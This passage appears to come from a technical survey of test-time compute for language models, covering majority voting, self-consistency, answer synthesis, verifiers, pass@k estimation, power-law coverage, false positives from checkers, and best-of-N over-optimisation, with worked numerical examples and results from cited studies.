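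1. Discard programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of them.
2. Have a separately trained model write new test inputs.
3. Run the remaining programs on these inputs, and group those that produce identical outputs.
4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

The new inputs do not need known correct outputs, because grouping depends only on whether the samples' outputs agree. As in a majority vote, the largest groups are the best candidates because errors tend to be scattered. With 100,000 samples per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%.

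The result depends on which inputs are used to compare the programs. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and one faulty program always returns the first. It agrees with every correct program on the input (5, 2), and differs from them only when the second number is larger, as in (2, 5). The method can also put correct programs in different groups when a problem allows several valid outputs.

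### Asking a model to choose the most consistent answer

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the language model to select the most consistent one. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, which is now obsolete, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for a majority vote and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On code generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, also now obsolete, it did nearly as well as grouping programs by their outputs, and it did not require running them.

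Selecting the most consistent answer also worked on free text. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of PaLM 2-L answers that a trained judge rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. On summaries of government reports, Rouge-1 rose from 38.8 to 40.2, and to 42.4 when the model was asked to select the most detailed summary instead.

The model can miscount or lose track of the candidates when there are many. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Ontalvilla and colleagues saw a similar decline with Llama 3.1-8B on HumanEval, and large sets of long outputs did not fit in the prompt. Ahmed and Elafifi found that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose among 16 samples this way on maths problems, it was 12 points less accurate than taking the first sample.

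Model judges can also favour a position in the list or a style of writing. Shuffling the samples barely changed the average results in the 2023 study, but other models may still have a position preference. A user can test for this by shuffling the same samples several times and checking whether the choice changes. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) raises the same concern about bias and adds that the extra prompt causes a delay, because the model must process all the samples again.

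### Writing a new answer from the samples

A model can also write a new answer from the samples. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, gave a model a problem with eight attempted solutions and told it that any, all or none of them might be correct. The model had to correct mistakes, fill gaps and write a final solution. The table shows percentage accuracy when Qwen3-1.7B wrote both the samples and the new solutions, before and after extra training for this task.

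| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Synthesis without extra training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Synthesis with extra training | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Coverage of the eight samples | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Without extra training, synthesis was no better overall than a vote. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Training only on cases where the majority was wrong gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, while adding half as many cases where the majority was right gave 50.0%.

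The trained model gained most over voting when the leading answer had few votes. When most samples agreed, it did about as well as a vote. Synthesis takes extra compute because the model must read eight solutions and write another, but it beat a vote over 16 samples on three of the four contests. The four-point gain on AIME 2025 is little more than one problem, although the trained model also scored higher on the other three contests.

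Unlike a vote, synthesis can return a correct answer that none of the samples gave. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with sets of eight wrong solutions. Their method briefly trains a small add-on to the model using the eight solutions, then has the model answer from the question alone. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 69.5% on AIME 2025, where a vote would score zero. But the same model scored 71.7% when it reasoned at length without seeing any of the solutions, so the trained model may have solved the problems afresh rather than repaired the wrong attempts. The evidence is better for sets in which a few solutions were correct, where the method beat the model's own long reasoning by about 10 points on average across ten benchmarks.

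Synthesis can also add very little. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites findings that the new output often copies one of the inputs, and argues that training a model to select a sample can work equally well. A vote may be enough on multiple-choice questions. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that synthesis beat majority voting on eight of nine datasets, all but a multiple-choice medical test.

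Recursive Self-Aggregation repeats the synthesis, using the solutions from each round as material for the next. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) drew 16 samples, then had the model write 16 new solutions, each based on four randomly chosen samples. After ten rounds, Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt. The comparison is between roughly 160 outputs and one, so it does not show how much of the gain came from synthesis rather than extra samples. Repeated synthesis can also spread a shared mistake, because the solutions become more alike with each round.

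### Voting on an agent's next action

A web agent chooses an action at every step, such as clicking a button or typing a search. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) sampled several candidate actions at each step and carried out the most common one. They tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on two benchmarks: WebArena-Lite, with 165 tasks, and Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on real websites.

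| Candidates per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, tasks completed | 38.8% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, tasks completed | 22.6% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, using 20 candidates took about 21 times as many tokens as using one and led to a third fewer completed tasks. These results come from a single run scored by a model judge. If the two sets of results were independent, the 7.5-point drop would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

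Lee and colleagues suggest that vote splitting was the likely cause. An agent that finds no result might end with "N/A" in one sample and "Not found" in another, and a vote on exact text would count these as different actions. In these runs, a language model merged equivalent actions before the vote, but it compared only actions of the same type on the same page element. A search and a menu click that led to the same page would therefore still have split the vote.

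A separate test on GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks, measured the effect of merging. Without merging, the success rate fell from 83.3% with one candidate to 80.1% with 32. Merging raised the rate slightly, from 83.3% to 84.5% with eight candidates and from 81.8% to 82.1% with 16. Even with merging, 16 candidates did worse than one, so vote splitting seems to explain only part of the decline. The most common action may also be wrong at some important steps, so larger votes do worse, and one bad action can spoil the rest of the task.

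Lee and colleagues also tried an arbiter, an extra call to the same model that is given the current page and the merged candidates and chooses one. With five candidates, this raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the arbiter sometimes overruled a good consensus. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten candidates were to scroll down, which was correct, but the arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples", and the task failed.

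Their adaptive method, Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), uses the arbiter only when the vote is close:

1. Sample several candidate actions, such as five, and merge the equivalent ones.
2. Calculate the margin, which is the leading action's share of the votes minus the runner-up's.
3. If the margin is large enough, carry out the leading action.
4. Otherwise, let the arbiter choose.

If the required margin is 0.5, a four-to-one vote is accepted because its margin is 0.6, while a three-to-two vote, with a margin of 0.2, goes to the arbiter. Another version of CATTS uses the entropy of the votes instead of the margin.

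With five candidates, CATTS completed 32.0% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web and 47.9% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 27.4% and 42.8% when the arbiter decided every step. It also used slightly fewer tokens. The CATTS scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from several thresholds tried on the same tasks. On WebArena-Lite, CATTS averaged 45.6% across all thresholds, still above the 42.4% for a plain vote. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a five-candidate vote scored 34.5%, no better than a single candidate, while the best CATTS setting reached 40.6%.

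## Sampling when answers can be checked

Choosing among samples becomes much easier when a program can test each answer. In the problem about Henry's bike trip, a checker can add up the distance before the first stop, the proposed answer and the distance after the second stop. For 25, the total is 20 + 25 + 15 = 60 miles, the length of the trip, while for 40 it is 75. The checker would pick 25 even if only one sample gave that answer and nine others gave 40. With a perfect checker, a system solves every question for which at least one sample is correct, so its accuracy equals its coverage.

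Answers can be checked for code with tests and for formal proofs. A benchmark's answer key lets researchers measure coverage, but it can't be used to check answers to new questions.

### Calculating pass@k

Researchers often call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, the coverage of one question is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. On one problem, a sample passed the tests with probability 0.17, so ten samples would include a passing program 84% of the time. On a harder problem, the probability was 0.005, so 100 samples would include a passing program only 39% of the time.

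In practice, p is unknown and has to be estimated. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate for any k up to n is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong samples. With ten samples, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

A simpler approach is to put the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula, which here gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. This estimate is too low on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and a researcher draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The probabilities of drawing zero, one and two correct samples are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The simple estimates for these outcomes are 0, 0.75 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.625. The standard estimates are 0, 1 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.75.

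Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Results from Codex-S, a further-trained version, show how much of such a gain depends on the checker. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when tests were used to choose the program, but only 44.5% when the program with the highest average log-probability was chosen. Because running model-written code is a security risk, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox that protected the host computer and the network.

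### Large Language Monkeys

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage with far more samples. Besides GSM8K and MATH, *Large Language Monkeys* used three tasks with automatic checkers:

- MiniF2F-MATH, 130 mathematics problems that call for a formal proof in the Lean 4 language;
- CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with test cases;
- SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub, where the model has to edit a codebase so that its tests pass.

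They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models. They also made 250 attempts at each SWE-bench Lite issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and each attempt was a complete session of searching and editing the code. The table shows some of the results. Bay and Yearick calculated the MATH figures from the released logs.

| Task and model | One sample | Many samples |
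|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 98% (10,000) |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48% | 98% (10,000) |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The SWE-bench Lite result attracted attention because the best system at the time solved 43% of the issues in a single attempt, using two stronger models. However, SWE-bench's tests come from the developers' fixes, so someone with a new bug would have to write suitable tests first. More samples also did not help the Pythia models, which solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

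Without the answer key, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH stopped improving after somewhere between 100 and a few hundred samples, whether answers were chosen by majority vote or by a reward model (a model trained to score responses).

These scores are now out of date. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 issues from the same benchmark family, and found that 474 of the issues had been resolved by at least one system. Repeated sampling with automatic checks is also used outside benchmarks. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan describe it as a backbone of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system for discovering algorithms. Much of the research since 2024 concerns checkers that make mistakes and samples that repeat the same failures. Mixed temperatures and mode-conditioning try to prevent this repetition.

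### Why average coverage follows a power law

Average accuracy is a poor predictor of how quickly coverage will rise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

On any one question, the probability that all k samples fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. This miss rate falls exponentially, since each new sample multiplies it by the same factor. But Brown and colleagues found that average coverage over a whole benchmark often followed a power law, in which halving the miss rate takes a fixed multiple of the samples already drawn. (Their fit uses the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost equal to the miss rate when coverage is high.)

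Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the two patterns are compatible if enough questions have a very low success probability. The calculation is simplest when success probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

1. The density of p is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1). A smaller α puts more questions close to zero.
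2. The average miss rate is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᵏ gives an expression of the same form, with β + k in place of β.
3. The average is therefore B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function, the integral of the expression in step 1. In terms of the gamma function, it equals Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k).
4. By Stirling's approximation, the last ratio approaches k^(−α) for large k, so the miss rate is roughly a constant times k^(−α).

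For example, α = 0.5 and β = 1 give an average success probability of one third. The table compares this spread of difficulty with a benchmark where every question has a success probability of one third.

| Miss rate after k samples | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of difficulty | 67% | 27% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Equal difficulty | 67% | 1.7% | about 0 | about 0 |

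After 100 samples, most of the questions still unsolved have success probabilities below about 1 in 100. Such questions make up 10% of this distribution. Halving the share of unsolved questions takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or four times as many here.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version. Coverage follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. In Brown and colleagues' Pythia data on MATH, the curves for individual problems were exponential, as expected. In a second dataset, on repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests, Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no large group of nearly impossible cases, and the average miss rate fell faster than any power law.

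The result also helps with forecasting. In simulated data, fitting the distribution of success probabilities recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. Neither method can guarantee full coverage, because coverage levels off below 100% if the model has no chance of solving some questions.

### When wrong answers pass

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false positive). Suppose a model is correct once in 1,000 samples, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 samples, about 10 are correct, but about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones also pass. An answer picked at random from those that pass has about a 9% chance of being correct.

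Iyengar gives an exact formula for this method. Let τ be the probability that a correct sample passes and f the probability that a wrong one does. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the checker accepts any given sample with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N samples, the chance of returning a correct answer is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the probability that at least one sample passes. The first is the probability that a passing sample is correct, and no number of samples can raise the result above it. For the example above:

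| Samples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | about 100% |
| Checker with 1% false positives | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With ten samples, the imperfect checker does almost as well as the perfect one, so a small trial would not reveal the problem. Forecasts from small trials can go wrong for the same reason. In simulations with an imperfect checker, Iyengar fitted power laws to up to 64 samples per question and extrapolated them to as many as 8,192. In one comparison, using 32 samples, the power laws had an average error of 7.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a method based on the formula.

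The formula also implies that a passing answer is more likely to be wrong if it took many attempts to find. The probability that a passing answer is wrong is f(1 − p)/s. If f is 0.2%, this is about 2% when one sample in ten passes and about 20% when one in 100 passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect and reports that human experts found more false positives among answers that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

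Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because another correct sample may pass. But it wastes samples, and some test suites do it often. Brown and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests rejected at least one of the dataset's own correct Python solutions on 35 of 122 problems. Some of the problems allowed several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same code.

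### Weak models, strong models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often code that passes its tests is wrong. They took programs that passed the original tests for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, and ran much larger test suites on them. One function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

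Code that passed the tests was wrong more often when it came from weaker models. Several of these models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited samples. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong code does damage. They scored a correct program as +1, no passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even if computation was free. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later ones go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

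Iyengar's 2026 retest found that, across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. About 15% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

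### Asking a judge more than once

Rerunning a fixed test suite adds nothing if its results are stable, but a language model judge can give different verdicts when run again. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling a/s only if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar tested this with eight judges, picking one at random for each call and taking the majority verdict.

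On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The share of problems solved barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote tended to confirm these mistakes. On GPQA, going to nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples to choose from, raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points.

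Averaging numerical scores has a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 scores instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came early. Averaging reduces random variation between scores, but not a judge's consistent errors.

### Best-of-N and over-optimisation

Many systems have only a trained model that scores each sample, not a pass-or-fail check. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples can lower the chance of success on a question with best-of-N, but never with a pass-or-fail checker.

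Suppose 30% of samples are correct and score 0.8, and almost all the others are wrong and score 0.5, but one sample in 1,000 is wrong and scores 0.99. Best-of-N succeeds if it draws at least one correct sample and none of these rare ones. The probability of this is 0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ, so accuracy is 30% with one sample, 96% with ten, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. A larger search is more likely to find the scorer's worst mistake. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and Cobbe and colleagues used it to explain why their verifier's accuracy fell beyond 400 samples.

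Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on the expected loss compared with a better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about

C/N + ε√N

Here C is larger when the model rarely produces good responses, and ε is the scorer's typical error. The first term shrinks with more samples and the second grows. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss does grow this way. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell while the chosen samples' scores kept rising.

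How soon the decline starts depends on the scorer. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy on Chinese college entrance questions fell from 43.1% with 32 samples to 39.3% with 128 when an older scorer, Math-Shepherd, chose the answers. With the paper's own 4-billion-parameter verifier, it rose from 54.5% to 57.4%. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found that the true quality of programs chosen by a learned verifier peaked at about 512 samples. Repeatedly running the 32 highest-scoring programs and retraining the verifier on the results roughly doubled the quality of its choices over ten rounds. Without retraining, quality declined slightly.

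Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy that does not always take the top score. Their method gives each response a weight of max(0, (score − λ)/β), where the user sets β and the program computes the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then accepts responses at random in proportion to their weights. For four equally likely responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method would return the best-scoring response about three times as often as the second, and never the other two. This weighting limits the influence of a rare response with a misleadingly high score, and drawing more samples does not push performance below a guaranteed level.

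### Correct answers reached by guessing

An answer key can also produce false positives, because a sample can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 13,312.

Those are the sample sizes from the temperature study by Wu and colleagues, who screened out such lucky guesses. Other evaluations can use the same method:

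1. Find the problems on which fewer than 3% of samples have the correct answer.
2. Give a strong model the reasoning from those samples, together with a solution written by a person.
3. Count a problem as solved only if the reasoning is valid.

Limiting the check to rarely solved problems keeps the workload manageable, and those are the problems where a few lucky guesses can change the result. The judge can also make mistakes, so a person should read some of the solutions it accepts.

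A model can reach correct answers through valid reasoning even on problems it rarely solves. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. On the five problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, they judged 11 of 15 solutions valid and one invalid. The other three came from a problem whose answer key was wrong.

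### Choosing how much to sample and how strictly to check

Iyengar's study also describes SPLIT, a method for setting up sampling and checking together. SPLIT estimates the quantities in the success formula from a small labelled pilot, then predicts which setup will solve the most new tasks within a budget.

One experiment used 22 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. A language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and the repository's tests determined whether it was. With a single attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding attempts with an estimated probability below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its results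 averaged 0.33 points below those of the best possible choice of filter, compared with 2.62 points below for always using 0.5.

Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs from Brown and colleagues' logs, using the public tests as the checker and the full test set to decide which programs were correct. Stopping at the first program that passed the public tests used 5% to 25% less of the budget, with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget. The gain was small because the 2024 models had no chance on most of the problems.

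Results from a pilot with one model may not apply to another. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a stronger model may need harder tests.

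## Sampling more or reasoning longer

A reasoning model checks some of its work within a single sample. In the problem about Henry's bike trip, it might first get 40, then reread the question and correct the answer to 25. Older models rarely went back like this, so retrying a step usually required a second sample. With a reasoning model, the user can use the same number of tokens for several samples or for one longer reasoning path.

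### How one sample came to contain several attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it trained such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer in the requested format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then scored each solution against the others for the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

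Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way without showing it any worked solutions. Its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer throughout training, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps, although the rewards did not depend on length or self-checking.

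The finished model, R1, generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% overall. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, generated 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o samples used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1's average, but barely raised GPT-4o's score.

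Some of that gap comes from other differences between the two models. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it shares R1's base model but lacks its training in long reasoning. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 with one sample, and R1 scored 79.8%.

### Reading pass@1, cons@64 and maj@k

Developers label their scores by how many samples they drew and what they did with them:

- pass@1 is single-sample accuracy, usually averaged over many samples per question;
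- cons@64 and maj@64 both mean the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples ("cons" is short for consensus);
- pass@64 is coverage with 64 samples.

The table shows early-2025 results on AIME 2024 from *DeepSeek-R1*. The two "Distill" models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on solutions R1 generated. Newer models have overtaken all four.

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
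| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Comparing one model's cons@64 with another's pass@1 can be misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model appears to beat R1 by 83.3% to 79.8%, but it needed 64 outputs per question to do so. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* made a related mistake in February 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* (2025) attributed a rise in R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 86.7% to a change in the reinforcement learning, when the higher figure was a vote over samples from the same model. (DeepSeek later revised the single-sample score to 77.9%.)

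R1's pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 90.0%, meaning that at least one of its 64 samples was correct on 27 of the 30 problems. The vote was correct on 26, so more votes could hardly have helped. Voting was still useful despite R1's long reasoning, since it closed about a third of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%. GPT-4o's vote closed less than 5% of the same gap.

### When the first answer is nearly always right

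Voting improves accuracy much less when a single sample is almost always correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost of one sample.

Suppose a user has 1,000 such questions. Going from one sample to three takes 2,000 more outputs and corrects 12 answers, or about 167 outputs per correction. Going from three to 15 takes 12,000 more outputs and corrects four more answers, or 3,000 per correction. The first step might be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences, but the second rarely would be.

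The measured differences are tiny. A gain of 1.6 points on all 500 problems is only eight problems, and two of those come from increasing the number of samples from three to 15. Loo also tested a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. With 20 samples, the model gained 0.4 points, or one question. Both benchmarks were already easy for these models, so the results provide little evidence about harder tasks.

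Loo also argues that extra samples can make a strong model worse, because Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples. This is weak evidence because a second model read all the reasoning paths and picked the most consistent answer, and such selectors can become less accurate when there are many candidates. With a plain vote, more samples only make the result more reliable on a question that a model answers correctly 98% of the time.

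### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on voting. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns long reasoning on or off. In the study that also tested weighted votes, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions answered the same questions both ways, with the same model weights and sampling settings.

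Althoubi measured how often two wrong samples for the same question agree. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, this probability is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five samples for Henry's trip are wrong, with three giving 40, one giving 45 and one giving 35, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. The table shows C averaged over questions with at least two wrong samples.

| Chance that two wrong answers match | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
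|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in 1,000. The comparisons are not fully independent, since the same two models appear throughout, and several of the differences are within the margin of error.

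The pattern also held when Althoubi looked only at questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine comparisons still had enough questions, and all nine pointed the same way. Harder questions therefore do not explain the pattern, even though reasoning leaves fewer questions with errors and these might invite a particular mistake. A plausible explanation is that reasoning corrects many random slips, so more of the remaining errors come from misunderstandings that recur in every sample.

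This should make voting less useful, and the raw gains seem to confirm it. On MATH-500, an eight-sample vote added 1.1 points for four models with reasoning and 3.5 points for four without (counting each Qwen3 model once in each mode). But the models with reasoning were already about 95% to 96% accurate, so they had much less room to improve. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the accuracy still available:

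(vote accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (1 − single-sample accuracy)

The models with reasoning gained 0.250 of what was left, and those without gained 0.249. On the other four benchmarks, the models with reasoning gained a larger share, 0.163 against 0.091.

Two opposing effects can produce this result. When fewer than half the samples for a question are correct, a vote succeeds only if the wrong answers are scattered, and reasoning makes them less scattered. But reasoning also makes such questions less common. Their share fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average for the Qwen3 models. On the remaining questions, where most samples are correct, a vote removes occasional errors even if the wrong answers agree.

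The evidence that the first effect makes voting less accurate is weaker than the evidence that errors match. Across all the models, a vote was correct on 9.8% of minority-correct questions with reasoning and 14.4% without, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without.

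The raw gain in accuracy still matters to users. Eight samples use about eight times as many tokens as one with reasoning on or off, and reasoning samples are longer, so on MATH-500 each point of accuracy gained from voting takes far more tokens with reasoning on.

### Parallel and sequential scaling with the same budget

Drawing more independent samples helps little on questions the model almost never solves, because every sample comes from the same distribution. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, 60 samples have only a 6% chance of including a correct answer, and that answer would still lose the vote. A longer reasoning path can do better if it raises the chance of success per attempt, for example by letting the model find an error that it never finds in short paths.

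Voting can work better than longer reasoning on easier questions. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time using 10,000 tokens. A majority vote over three such samples raises this to 64.8%, so a single 30,000-token path is better only if the extra length raises the success rate above 64.8%.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several strategies with eight open-weight models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Most strategies started with eight samples, then either voted over all of them or used only the shortest or longest. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

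| Model | Vote over all eight | Shortest only | Longest only | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

No strategy was best for every model and task, but majority voting was the most dependable. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it when the compute budget is large. When the budget is small, they recommend a single greedy output for models such as Qwen3-32B, and stopping at the first sample to finish for models such as R1.

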